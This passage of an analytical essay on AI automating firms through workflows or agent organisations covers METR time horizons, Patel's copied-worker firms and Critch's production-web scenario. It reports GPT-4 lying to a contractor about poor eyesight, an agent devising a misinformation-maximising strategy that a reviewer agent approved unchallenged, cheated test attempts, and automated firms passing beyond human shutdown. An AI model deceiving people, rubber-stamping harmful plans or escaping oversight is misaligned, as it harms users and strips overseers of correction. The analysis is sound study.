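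Meyerson and colleagues used each model call to make a single move. They gave it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. Their software repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs of errors in the model's reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, completed the puzzle this way without a mistake.

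If the right answer comes up with probability p and has one rival, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With one error in a thousand, a lead of two votes would get through all million moves about 35% of the time and a lead of three 99.9% of the time, which is why three was enough. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

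Voting fails if every attempt makes the same mistake. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds to settle. A bigger limitation is that the researchers supplied both the strategy and the list of steps. That was possible because a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle and its steps are always clear, whereas an insurer has no such list for an unfamiliar kind of claim.

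Agents can check their own work too, so the arithmetic alone does not favour fixed workflows. The case for workflows also depends on how reliably agents check. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, scored 16 points out of 20 but dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. The agent noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, then went on to the next job without checking whether the correction had worked. A workflow could have compared the two dates with one line of code, if somebody had thought to include that check.

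*Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using models to answer questions about computer programs. With the open model Qwen 72B, an agent free to choose its own tools answered 25.0% correctly, while a more structured method answered 58.3% correctly. The agent solved no problem that the structured method had missed. These were small models in one narrow field, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. *Less Is More* also acknowledges that its data are consistent with compounding errors but do not isolate them as the cause.

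Better models gradually reduce the advantage of checking. A model that gets 99.8% of steps right finishes 90% of 50-step claims without checks. But the advantage returns on longer jobs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that even 99.9% accuracy per step gives only a 90.5% success rate over 100 steps, too low for a company that handles millions of transactions a year. Checking therefore remains useful as long as companies keep giving their systems longer jobs, but that doesn't mean people must set the steps in advance.

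### The production web

Competition drives much of the automation in Cotton-Barratt's story. Companies that are slow to adopt AI lose on price, and many close in the mid to late 2030s. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had described the same pressure in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, but his story ends much worse.

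In Critch's main story, rival technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, and soon it replaces managers at many levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated firms then trade mainly with one another, because involving people slows deals down. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics can supply one another with everything they need, forming a network Critch calls the "production web".

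People do well at first, because goods are cheap and workers leave with generous payments. But directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content, and there are few legal grounds to object while prices are falling. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, nobody can shut the companies down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which the machines don't need.

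Critch told the story several times with different details to show that the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, in another the banks automate to keep up, and in a third, DAOs that developers build with free bargaining software lead to the same outcome within a couple of years. He compared this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front and even if one of them wanders off for a while. On this view, making each AI system safe may not be enough, because the pressure to produce would lead to the same outcome in another way.

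Scott Alexander had published a shorter version of the idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), weeks before the attack on The DAO. He imagined someone combining a fund like The DAO with a successful automated investor, then automating governance and labour, until corporations had no owners but themselves.

Critch and Russell (2023) revised the story in *TASRA* and reduced it to four steps. AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Control then passes to AI through competition, because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with one another. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Once the firms can supply themselves, they have no commercial reason to look after anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story in an order closer to Cotton-Barratt's, with automation spreading from department to department before it reaches management. Human workers end up moving boxes from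 a warehouse to a loading dock on instructions sent to their smartphones.

In the discussion below Critch's post, other safety researchers asked why software that really serves its owners would ruin them. Critch answered that the owners would loosen their own control. An automated chief executive would consult the board at first, but the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to stop asking. Every board would do the same while wishing that the others would not. His critics replied that software which departs from its owners' wishes as soon as they stop checking is badly made, and that making each system reliably honest and obedient would remove most of the danger. They also expected governments, which regulate companies over far smaller harms, to step in once honest AI advisers had warned them.

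The critics seem right that the story needs some failure inside individual companies as well as competition between them. But Critch's answer describes a believable way for that failure to begin, because dropping reviews one at a time is also how Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent.

In the same discussion as his scenarios, Critch gave a probability of 10% or more that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3% that a single power would take over. Cotton-Barratt's companies cause less harm of the kind that ends up in court, on average, than the human-run firms they replace. The stories share a mechanism but differ on whether anyone can still correct it late in the process.

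### Too slow, or too sudden

One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay doubted that companies would have time for this redesign. If AI speeds up its own development, workflows could stop being the best way to use it almost as soon as they become popular. In the story, technological progress in the early 2030s is only about one and a half to two times as fast as a decade earlier, and research is one of the last fields to use automated groups. If progress were much faster, systems that didn't need the redesign would arrive before companies had finished it.

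History suggests that the rebuilding is slow. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, imagines a farmer in 1885, when electric power and the petrol engine were appearing. The farmer could easily have predicted an electric lamp in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. The large gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, but tractors needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics, and thirty years later the farmer would still have been waiting for many of them.

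Bryan argues that general agents face the same delay, even though they might seem able to take over an existing job and leave the company as it was. Workers can try a chatbot on their own, but an agent that buys parts for a carmaker needs information about what the rest of the company is planning, and it must get this from employees who may have reasons to hide it. Someone also has to decide who signs a 20,000-page contract that no person can read. Bryan therefore expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years.

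Cotton-Barratt answers the problem of speed by having AI do the redesigning. But a system that can study a whole company, decide what to change and carry out the change over several months is an agent by the definition used here, and a fairly general one. By 2041 in the story, AI proposes new businesses and builds their core systems. The claim that general agents played little part is convincing for the 2020s and early 2030s, but much less so once companies automate the redesign itself. Ngo similarly doubted that the system coordinating Drexler's services could stay narrow.

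The same reader objected that management consists of many tasks, which machines will not master all at once. Software that tracks project deadlines has plenty of examples to learn from and can be useful even if it is mediocre, because a small firm that cannot afford a project manager has nothing to lose. Software that sets a company's strategy would have few examples to learn from, and a mediocre strategy can ruin the firm. On this view, the least plausible part of the sequence is that whole layers of management are rapidly automated soon after 2032. The objection is consistent with the idea behind the essay, since it only extends to managers the piece-by-piece approach that Cotton-Barratt takes to everyone else's work.

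Cotton-Barratt's and Critch's arguments both depend on competition hurting firms that keep people in charge. A later review of Critch's post questioned this, noting that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to the most efficient arrangement. An insurer with loyal customers and a strong brand might keep its human managers for decades after a cheaper rival dismissed its own.

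The law could also keep people in work without keeping them in control. In one reply that continues the story of *Looking back from 2041*, most people still work 40 hours a week because regulations require a human in the loop. They borrow heavily for the credentials these jobs require, then spend much of their pay on the latest AI because only it can understand contracts written by other AI. The reply is satire, but the directors in Cotton-Barratt's own story are in much the same position, since they sit on the board because the law requires it and leave most of the work to a machine.

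## The case for organisations made of AI agents

In *Looking back from 2041*, companies become automated without much help from general agents. Other forecasters expected developers to build capable agents first, and large numbers of those agents to then form an organisation.

### What Sutskever saw in a video game

In 2023 Ross Andersen interviewed Sutskever for *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, an article in *The Atlantic*. When they discussed whether OpenAI would build a model with agency, Sutskever brought up the programs it had trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The programs worked together so well that they seemed to communicate by "telepathy", and watching them had helped him imagine a superintelligence. He said he thought of future AI "as an automated organization that does science and engineering and development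 and manufacturing". It might act through hundreds or thousands of robot bodies, and its member AIs would communicate at high speed, like bees in a hive. He also called it an autonomous corporation, and guessed that one could be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. Five copies of one neural network each controlled one character. They seemed telepathic because they had identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and received nearly identical information, since teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. Each copy kept its own running memory of the game, and its input included which character it was playing. The researchers also had each copy predict which enemy buildings its character would help to destroy.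 Several times in the first game against the champions, all five predicted that they would join an attack, and they did. When one or two predicted that they would not, the replay showed them busy elsewhere on the map.

This is good evidence that copies can coordinate closely, but the conditions were very favourable. All five had the same goal, and each game ended in a win or a loss after about 45 minutes. The developers also limited the choice to 17 of the game's 117 characters and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. Andersen notes that the skill never carried over to other settings. Sutskever's forecast depends on general ability as well as coordination, and the game demonstrated only coordination.

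In the same article, Altman responded to tests in which GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had asked a human contractor for help with a CAPTCHA and claimed to have poor eyesight. He described GPT-4 as much more like a tool than a creature. He said it could look through an email thread or help to make a reservation, but it did not pursue a goal continuously over long periods. He also said on The New Yorker's *The Political Scene*, "I don't believe we're on a path to build a creature."

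Altman's and Sutskever's views were compatible, since Sutskever made clear that he was not talking about GPT-4, and a corporation is not a creature. Altman also told Andersen that it might be prudent to deliberately build an AI with true agency before the technology became too powerful, so that people could get used to it.

### OpenAI's five levels

A year later OpenAI put organisations at the top of its own scale of progress. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024), the company showed employees the scale at a meeting in July 2024 and planned to share it with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels:

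1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do.
3. Agents, which take actions. OpenAI had in mind systems that could spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organisations, meaning "AI that can do the work of an organization".

OpenAI's leaders placed their systems on the first level and close to the second.

Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale does not mention AGI, although building AGI was the company's stated purpose. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful with the term, because its agreement with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

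Another critic objected that the top levels already describe superintelligence. Bostrom had counted a system as superintelligent if it achieved superior performance by combining many lesser intelligences, and an AI organisation could fit that description. AI that could do all the work of Google would far exceed any individual, but AI that could run a grocery shop might not. The same critic doubted the order of the levels. OpenAI's leaders compared the second level to a person with a doctorate, but many grocery shops and taxi companies run without anyone who has one. The critic also thought that AI might be able to do the work of an organisation, the fifth level, before it could innovate, the fourth.

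OpenAI's fifth level also supports Sutskever's forecast less strongly than its name suggests. OpenAI defined the level by the work done, so a single very capable agent could meet the definition.

### What a company could do with copies

Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI explained how an organisation of agents would work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, tried to in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumed that AI could do almost anything a person can, and asked what a company would gain by using AI in every job, including chief executive. He gave his answer a 25% chance of being roughly right.

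Patel's first argument is that AI workers can be copied. A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train that person, but with AI it would need only more computers. Copying would also spread the cost of training. If teaching a model everything about insurance law cost 10 million dollars, making 10,000 copies would bring the cost down to 1,000 dollars per expert. The company could also copy managers and whole teams that had worked well together. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could then review every change to a program and answer every customer. This goes further than Leavitt and Whisler, who expected computers to let the people at the top follow everything below them.

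The copies would also pool what they learned. Patel's central model, "mega-Sundar", sends out copies and might absorb what they learn through written summaries, direct changes to its parameters, or latent representations, the lists of numbers a network uses to handle information internally. People take years to pass on what they know, whereas a new copy would start with everything the central model knows. Like Drexler, Patel cites Tesla's cars, which pool their experience, but he uses them to suggest that a whole company could have something like a single memory.

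But sharing experience is harder than sharing files. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count shared experience among the advantages of digital intelligence, but warn that a record of another system's decisions may lack the causal information a learner needs. Suppose one copy refuses a claim because of something the customer said by phone, and the record contains only the claim and the refusal. Another copy that learns from this record may start refusing similar claims for no good reason.

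In Patel's company, filling a post costs only as much as the computing it uses, so the company can spend most on the decisions that matter most. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend 100 billion dollars a year on running mega-Sundar, which could simulate how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay, then evaluate a thousand alternatives. If a decision is worth 200 billion dollars and more thought improves the result by 1%, spending up to 2 billion dollars on that thought is worthwhile. But the thinking helps only if the simulation resembles the world, and regulators and rivals react to what a company does and may be running simulations of their own. Dubarle saw the same difficulty in his governing machine.

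Most posts would need much less computing. Patel expects the copies in ordinary posts to be distilled specialists, which are small models trained to reproduce what a larger model does. He thinks they would still have a lot of general knowledge, because storing facts takes few parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters already stored more information about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. If human-level intelligence takes more than a trillion parameters, a specialist could store all those facts in less than 1% of its size. A workforce of such specialists would be closer to Drexler's services than the picture of 30,000 identical Pichais suggests.

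Patel considers selection among firms the most profound change. Selection needs offspring that resemble their parents, and successful companies rarely have any because nobody can copy the people in them, a point he takes from Gwern. An automated firm could copy itself, and the versions that did best would survive in the market. An investor could give a hundred copies of Elon Musk $100 million each and set them to work in a hundred industries. This selection would favour whatever makes firms multiply, which is only partly what their owners and customers want. Critch's production web story describes where this difference could lead.

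### How large such a company could grow

A firm that can copy any worker it needs may seem to have no reason to buy from other firms, so the first fully automated company might take over the whole economy. Patel examines this possibility using the British economist Ronald Coase's theory of why companies exist. People could hire one another for every task on the open market, but finding suppliers, agreeing on prices and writing contracts all cost money. A company avoids many of these costs by keeping people on its staff, but has to pay for managers and meetings. Coase argued that a company will grow until arranging one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside. Patel concludes that AI will probably make firms much larger by making internal coordination much cheaper.

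That follows only if costs fall further inside companies than between them. Suppose an insurer keeps its own inspectors because arranging a fridge inspection costs 10 dollars with its own staff and would cost 12 dollars with an outside firm. If AI cuts the internal cost to 1 dollar and leaves the outside cost alone, the insurer has good reason to take on many other kinds of work. But agents can also look for suppliers, negotiate and check contracts. If they bring the outside cost down to 50 cents, the insurer should close its inspection department. Tomašev and colleagues point to new technical standards that let agents find and use one another's skills, which would reduce costs between firms. On Coase's theory, AI could therefore produce giant companies or a great many tiny ones.

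Patel gives another reason to doubt that one firm would end up owning everything. A company needs an outside measure of whether its plans are working, and in a market economy profits and losses provide one. An insurer's departments may all meet their targets for speed while customers leave because the payouts are unfair, and falling profits will eventually reveal the mistake. A firm that had absorbed its rivals would find this out later, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Following Gwern, Patel expects the market to remain a slow but unbiased check on firms' internal plans. He adds that better software may let firms grow much larger before their plans stop matching what the market rewards.

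One reader of the essay asked who would buy the products if firms replaced their staff with AI. A firm that does this saves money, but its former employees were other firms' customers. Google, for instance, depends on advertisers who need people with wages to spend. The objection raises a serious question about who would share in the proceeds, but it would not stop any single firm from automating, because each firm keeps its own savings and loses only a few of its customers.

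### From lesser agents to general intelligence and beyond

Patel starts with agents that can do anything a person can. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "patchwork" hypothesis, under which general intelligence may first appear across a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results.

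However, these four agents differ mainly in their tools, so one general model with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could write the same report. The hypothesis depends on agents differing in ability or cost. Besides the savings from cheaper specialists, Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent worse at others.

The network could form without anyone planning it as a company. Agents might buy one another's skills in a market, or a better coordinating program might suddenly make an existing network far more capable. The agents might also hire people for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a general intelligence, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents alone set the objectives. They expect how fast the network grows to depend partly on the cost of putting agents to work in companies. While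 that cost is high, the network will stay sparse. If common standards bring it close to zero, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

The hypothesis is that a patchwork of agents will become general before any single agent does, so rapid progress in single models counts against it. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. Genewein and colleagues list much larger jobs from 2026, such as translating Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. Jobs of this size may involve many agents working in parallel, so they don't refute the hypothesis. But if single agents become general soon, the patchwork will have had little time to do so first.

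*From AGI to ASI* considers how AI that has already reached the level of an average person might become superintelligent. It counts an AI as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could operate together. In the first three, developers keep scaling up models, discover new methods, or use AI to improve AI. In the fourth, many agents combine into group agents, such as fully automated corporations, that could solve problems no member could solve alone.

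Part of the case for group agents is that they could add members very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which takes account of better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. They compare this with research on computer chips, where keeping up the historical rate of progress takes about 18 times as many people as in the 1970s, and training those people took decades. At tenfold growth, a budget that runs one artificial researcher today could run 18 in about 15 months.

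Adding workers does not automatically make an organisation more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to people working in parallel and having different specialities. Present-day groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel. They often specialise only superficially, because each member is the same general model with different instructions. Experiments on agent teams have begun to test whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than this.

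The forecasts also assume very different abilities in the agents that first form an organisation.

| Forecast | What each agent can do | What the agents add up to | How firm the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023 | Unspecified | A corporation as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles | An expectation without a date |
| OpenAI's levels, 2024 | Act for days, and later help with invention | AI that does the work of an organisation | A company's scale of progress, without dates |
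| Patel, 2025 | Almost anything a person can | A company that runs much like a single mind and can copy itself | 25% confidence |
| Tomašev and colleagues, 2025 | Less than a general intelligence | General intelligence | A hypothesis that deserves serious consideration |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | About as much as an average person | Superintelligence | One of four possible routes |

### Whether copies agree and understand one another

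The case for these organisations is much stronger if agents cooperate better than employees do. Employers face a principal–agent problem when an employee's aims differ from theirs and they cannot easily check the employee's work. Patel writes that his company would have no such problem among its staff, and he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Tomašev and colleagues make the weaker claim that a group has less misalignment within it if its members are copies of one model.

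The weaker claim is reasonable, since copies have no careers to protect and no families to support. But copies given different instructions can still disagree. If an insurer tells one copy to reduce fraud and another to keep customers happy, they will disagree about a doubtful claim, much as two people in those posts would. Distillation and separate experience would also make the copies less alike over time. A thousand copies would meet many different situations, which relates to a worry Sutskever raised in *The Atlantic*. He compared a powerful AI to an 18-year-old leaving for college, whose small misunderstandings may grow in new situations.

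Even when the copies agree, they may all be wrong. Companies rely on auditors and colleagues with different views to catch mistakes, but a copy reviewing another copy's work is likely to have the same blind spots. Removing conflict from a company can therefore also remove some of its checks.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence against the stronger claims, because each of their groups ran on a single model. In one run of the news recommender, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, which attracted more views, and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. It was supposed to check the work and instead deferred, so neither a garbled message nor rivalry explains the failure. Reviewers in these software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever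 passed.

Those agents communicated in ordinary text, and Patel expects future copies to exchange latent representations, which would preserve detail that words lose. But a large company would still produce too much for every agent to read. If a million agents each produced 1,000 words an hour, a chief executive that read everything would have to read a billion words an hour. If every agent read every other agent's work, the total would be about a million times greater. Reading takes computing time, so the company will have to summarise, and summaries leave things out. Patel includes summaries among the ways to merge what copies learn. In a footnote, he suggests that companies may want to limit how much agents can send each other, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

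An organisation of AI agents could lose much less information than a human one, because a coordinating agent may be able to deal directly with far more subordinates than a human manager can. In a company of 200,000 where each manager handles seven people, news from the bottom passes through seven handovers to reach the top. If each manager could handle 1,000, it would pass through two. If each handover preserved 90% of what matters, 48% would reach the top of the first company and 81% would reach the top of the second. OpenAI Five largely avoided this loss because a team of five was small enough to show every member nearly everything.

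Patel concedes that the conflict between shareholders and managers would get worse. AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now, so shareholders would find it even harder to tell whether the managers were serving them. In a human company, an employee who disagrees with the chief executive may warn the shareholders or a regulator. Copies of the chief executive would rarely disagree, so shareholders could lose that warning.

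## Open-ended agents or fixed workflows: what was put to work

Gwern expected competition to push companies towards agents that act without waiting for approval. Cotton-Barratt imagined companies reorganising one job after another into steps that machines already do well. By December 2026, companies had been using language models in both ways for about three years, so there is now some evidence on how each works in practice. Most of it concerns software, where people took up agents early, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

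### What engineers advised in 2024

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic published "Building effective agents", a guide drawing on their work with dozens of teams building such systems. It distinguishes workflows, which follow steps fixed in code, from agents, which choose their own steps.

They advised developers to start with a single call to a model before trying a workflow or an agent. For many products, one call is enough if it includes the right documents and a few examples, and developers should add more only when it measurably improves the results. For products that need more, they described five kinds of workflow as well as agents.

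| Design | How it works | When Anthropic advised it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each call works on the previous call's output, with checks in between | The job divides cleanly into fixed steps |
| Routing | One call sorts the request, and software sends it to a specialised next step | Requests fall into distinct kinds that are easy to tell apart |
| Parallel calls | Several calls do different parts of a job, or do the same part and vote | Speed matters, or several attempts give more confidence |
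| Orchestrator and workers | A central model divides up the job and gives the pieces to other calls | Nobody can list the pieces in advance |
| Evaluator loop | One call writes, another criticises, and the first revises | The criteria are clear and criticism improves the result |
| Agent | A model uses tools in a loop and chooses each action after seeing the last result | Nobody can predict the number of steps, and the owner has some trust in the model's decisions |

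The orchestrator is hard to classify. Anthropic counts it as a workflow, but its central model determines the subtasks, so it is close to an agent in the sense used here. Real products lie along a scale between the two, and a survey that counts "agents" may include many systems near the workflow end.

An agent takes little code, since it is usually a model using tools in a loop, with a limit on the number of rounds in case it never finishes. More of the work goes into its surroundings. While building an agent to repair programs, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on its tools than on its instructions. The model made mistakes with file locations after moving to another folder, so they changed the tool to require the full location every time, and the mistakes stopped. Simon's two options, an adaptable machine and simpler surroundings, can therefore be combined, because even an adaptable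 model works better when people simplify its surroundings.

Schluntz and Zhang saw the most promise for agents in customer support and programming, partly because success is easy to recognise in both. Some vendors of support agents were confident enough to charge only for the cases their agents resolved. In programming, an agent can test its code and use any failures to try again. But a support agent that looks up orders and issues refunds still has a narrow job, so recommending agents for that work is very different from recommending them as general workers.

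### From AutoGPT to coding agents

Programmers had tried the same loop much earlier. Users gave AutoGPT, a free program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, a role and a few goals, such as studying a market and writing a report on it. The program then prompted GPT-4 to write a plan, criticise it and choose a command, such as a web search. It ran the command, gave the model the result and prompted it for the next command. AutoGPT became famous within weeks, but it often repeated steps or strayed from its goal, and few people got much finished work out of it.

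The model was the weak part. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Running the model in a loop let it attempt much longer jobs but didn't make any single step more reliable, so errors accumulated as they did in the 50-step insurance claim.

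Models then improved, especially after OpenAI and others began using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason through problems. Developers also concentrated on programming, where tests give an agent the accurate feedback that AutoGPT lacked on most tasks. Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. Both can read a project, change several files, run the tests and use the errors to decide what to change next.

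Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Altman had said that agents might join the workforce in 2025. To the extent that they did, they worked mainly as programmers.

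### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how large a job such an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length.

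The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the length. If t is the length of a task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a two-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is only what the curve implies, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would need many more very short tasks. Both sides can therefore cite the same model. A researcher who can throw away half the results can give it eight-hour tasks. An insurer that needs 99 payments in 100 to be right can use it only for steps of about five minutes, and will want a workflow to put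 them in.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though newspapers often mistakenly describe it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Success also varies less smoothly than the curve. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

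### From 30 seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours (on a revised set of tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

All but the last of these figures are in Lee's article. The last is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that METR published on 20 November 2026. They added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to METR's set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a little faster than the 131 days that METR (2026) had calculated in January for the period since 2023.

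The recent figures are rough. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that task set. The new set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

Equal multiples on this scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On this reading, much of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 was easy to achieve, and the progress since then is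 more impressive than it looks on the chart.

The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues asked them to design new tests of AI that METR itself could use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects the difference to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Because there were only a few judgement tasks, the results are a poor guide to how fast models will improve at such work.

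### The same kind of agent on a company's own work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unlike real jobs for the chart to be much evidence about automation. A computer scores them, which rules out most work that needs a value judgement. They involve no interaction with other agents, few limit the available resources, and mistakes along the way rarely have consequences. METR had listed these differences itself, and it warns that its figures are closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could do.

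OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks for its staff without help. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a β of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's own tasks, the best models had by then reached a horizon of a working week.

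The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches the same adjusted figure for OpenAI from the company's data, and about nine minutes for Google. According to Faisal's account of the essay, projections from METR's chart are 41 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 33 times higher than Google's, which would mean about eleven hours and five hours. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do at work and are drifting further from reality.

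The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of tasks differ in type as well as in how tidy they are. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers, so the average depends heavily on what the staff asked for. OpenAI's figures also rose quickly, with the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

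The gap between two hours and a week matters for the dispute over workflows because METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and easy to check, and a manager who rebuilds a job for machines is trying to give it those properties. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much that rebuilding helps. An agent has the shorter horizon on office work as it stands, and a company that can make its work more like METR's tasks gets closer to the longer one.

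### How far people let agents run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the best survey of what companies deployed, drew on interviews with 20 teams and responses from 306 practitioners, including 86 with systems in deployment. It found that 68% of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. About 70% used a ready-made model with written instructions rather than further training, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results. Teams relied on the design of the whole system, rather than better algorithms, to make their systems reliable.

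An insurer with a system like Allianz's Nemo, which follows a fixed routine and then stops for a person, would fit this description well. Many of the companies in Cotton-Barratt's story would too, at least at its start. But the survey describes only 2025, and a step could be anything from retrieving a customer's address to running a program for an hour.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a different picture, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's models. The typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months to January 2026. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that people gave agents longer jobs as they came to trust them, and that the models could already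 have done more than they were asked to do.

Experience also changed how people supervised Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. As people stopped approving every action, Karnofsky's tool turned into an agent, although they still watched it and stepped in. On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

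The two studies need not conflict, because a programmer watching an agent can undo its changes to a file, while a company often cannot undo what its system has said to a customer. Nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic saw among its business customers was software engineering. In May 2026, when a new model had pushed METR's measurements to their limit, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that another record would not by itself persuade large companies to hand over control. If the obstacle is trust, the ten-step limit will loosen as companies gain experience, but if it is unreliability, loosening the limit will take better models or better checks.

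### A program rewritten in 11 days

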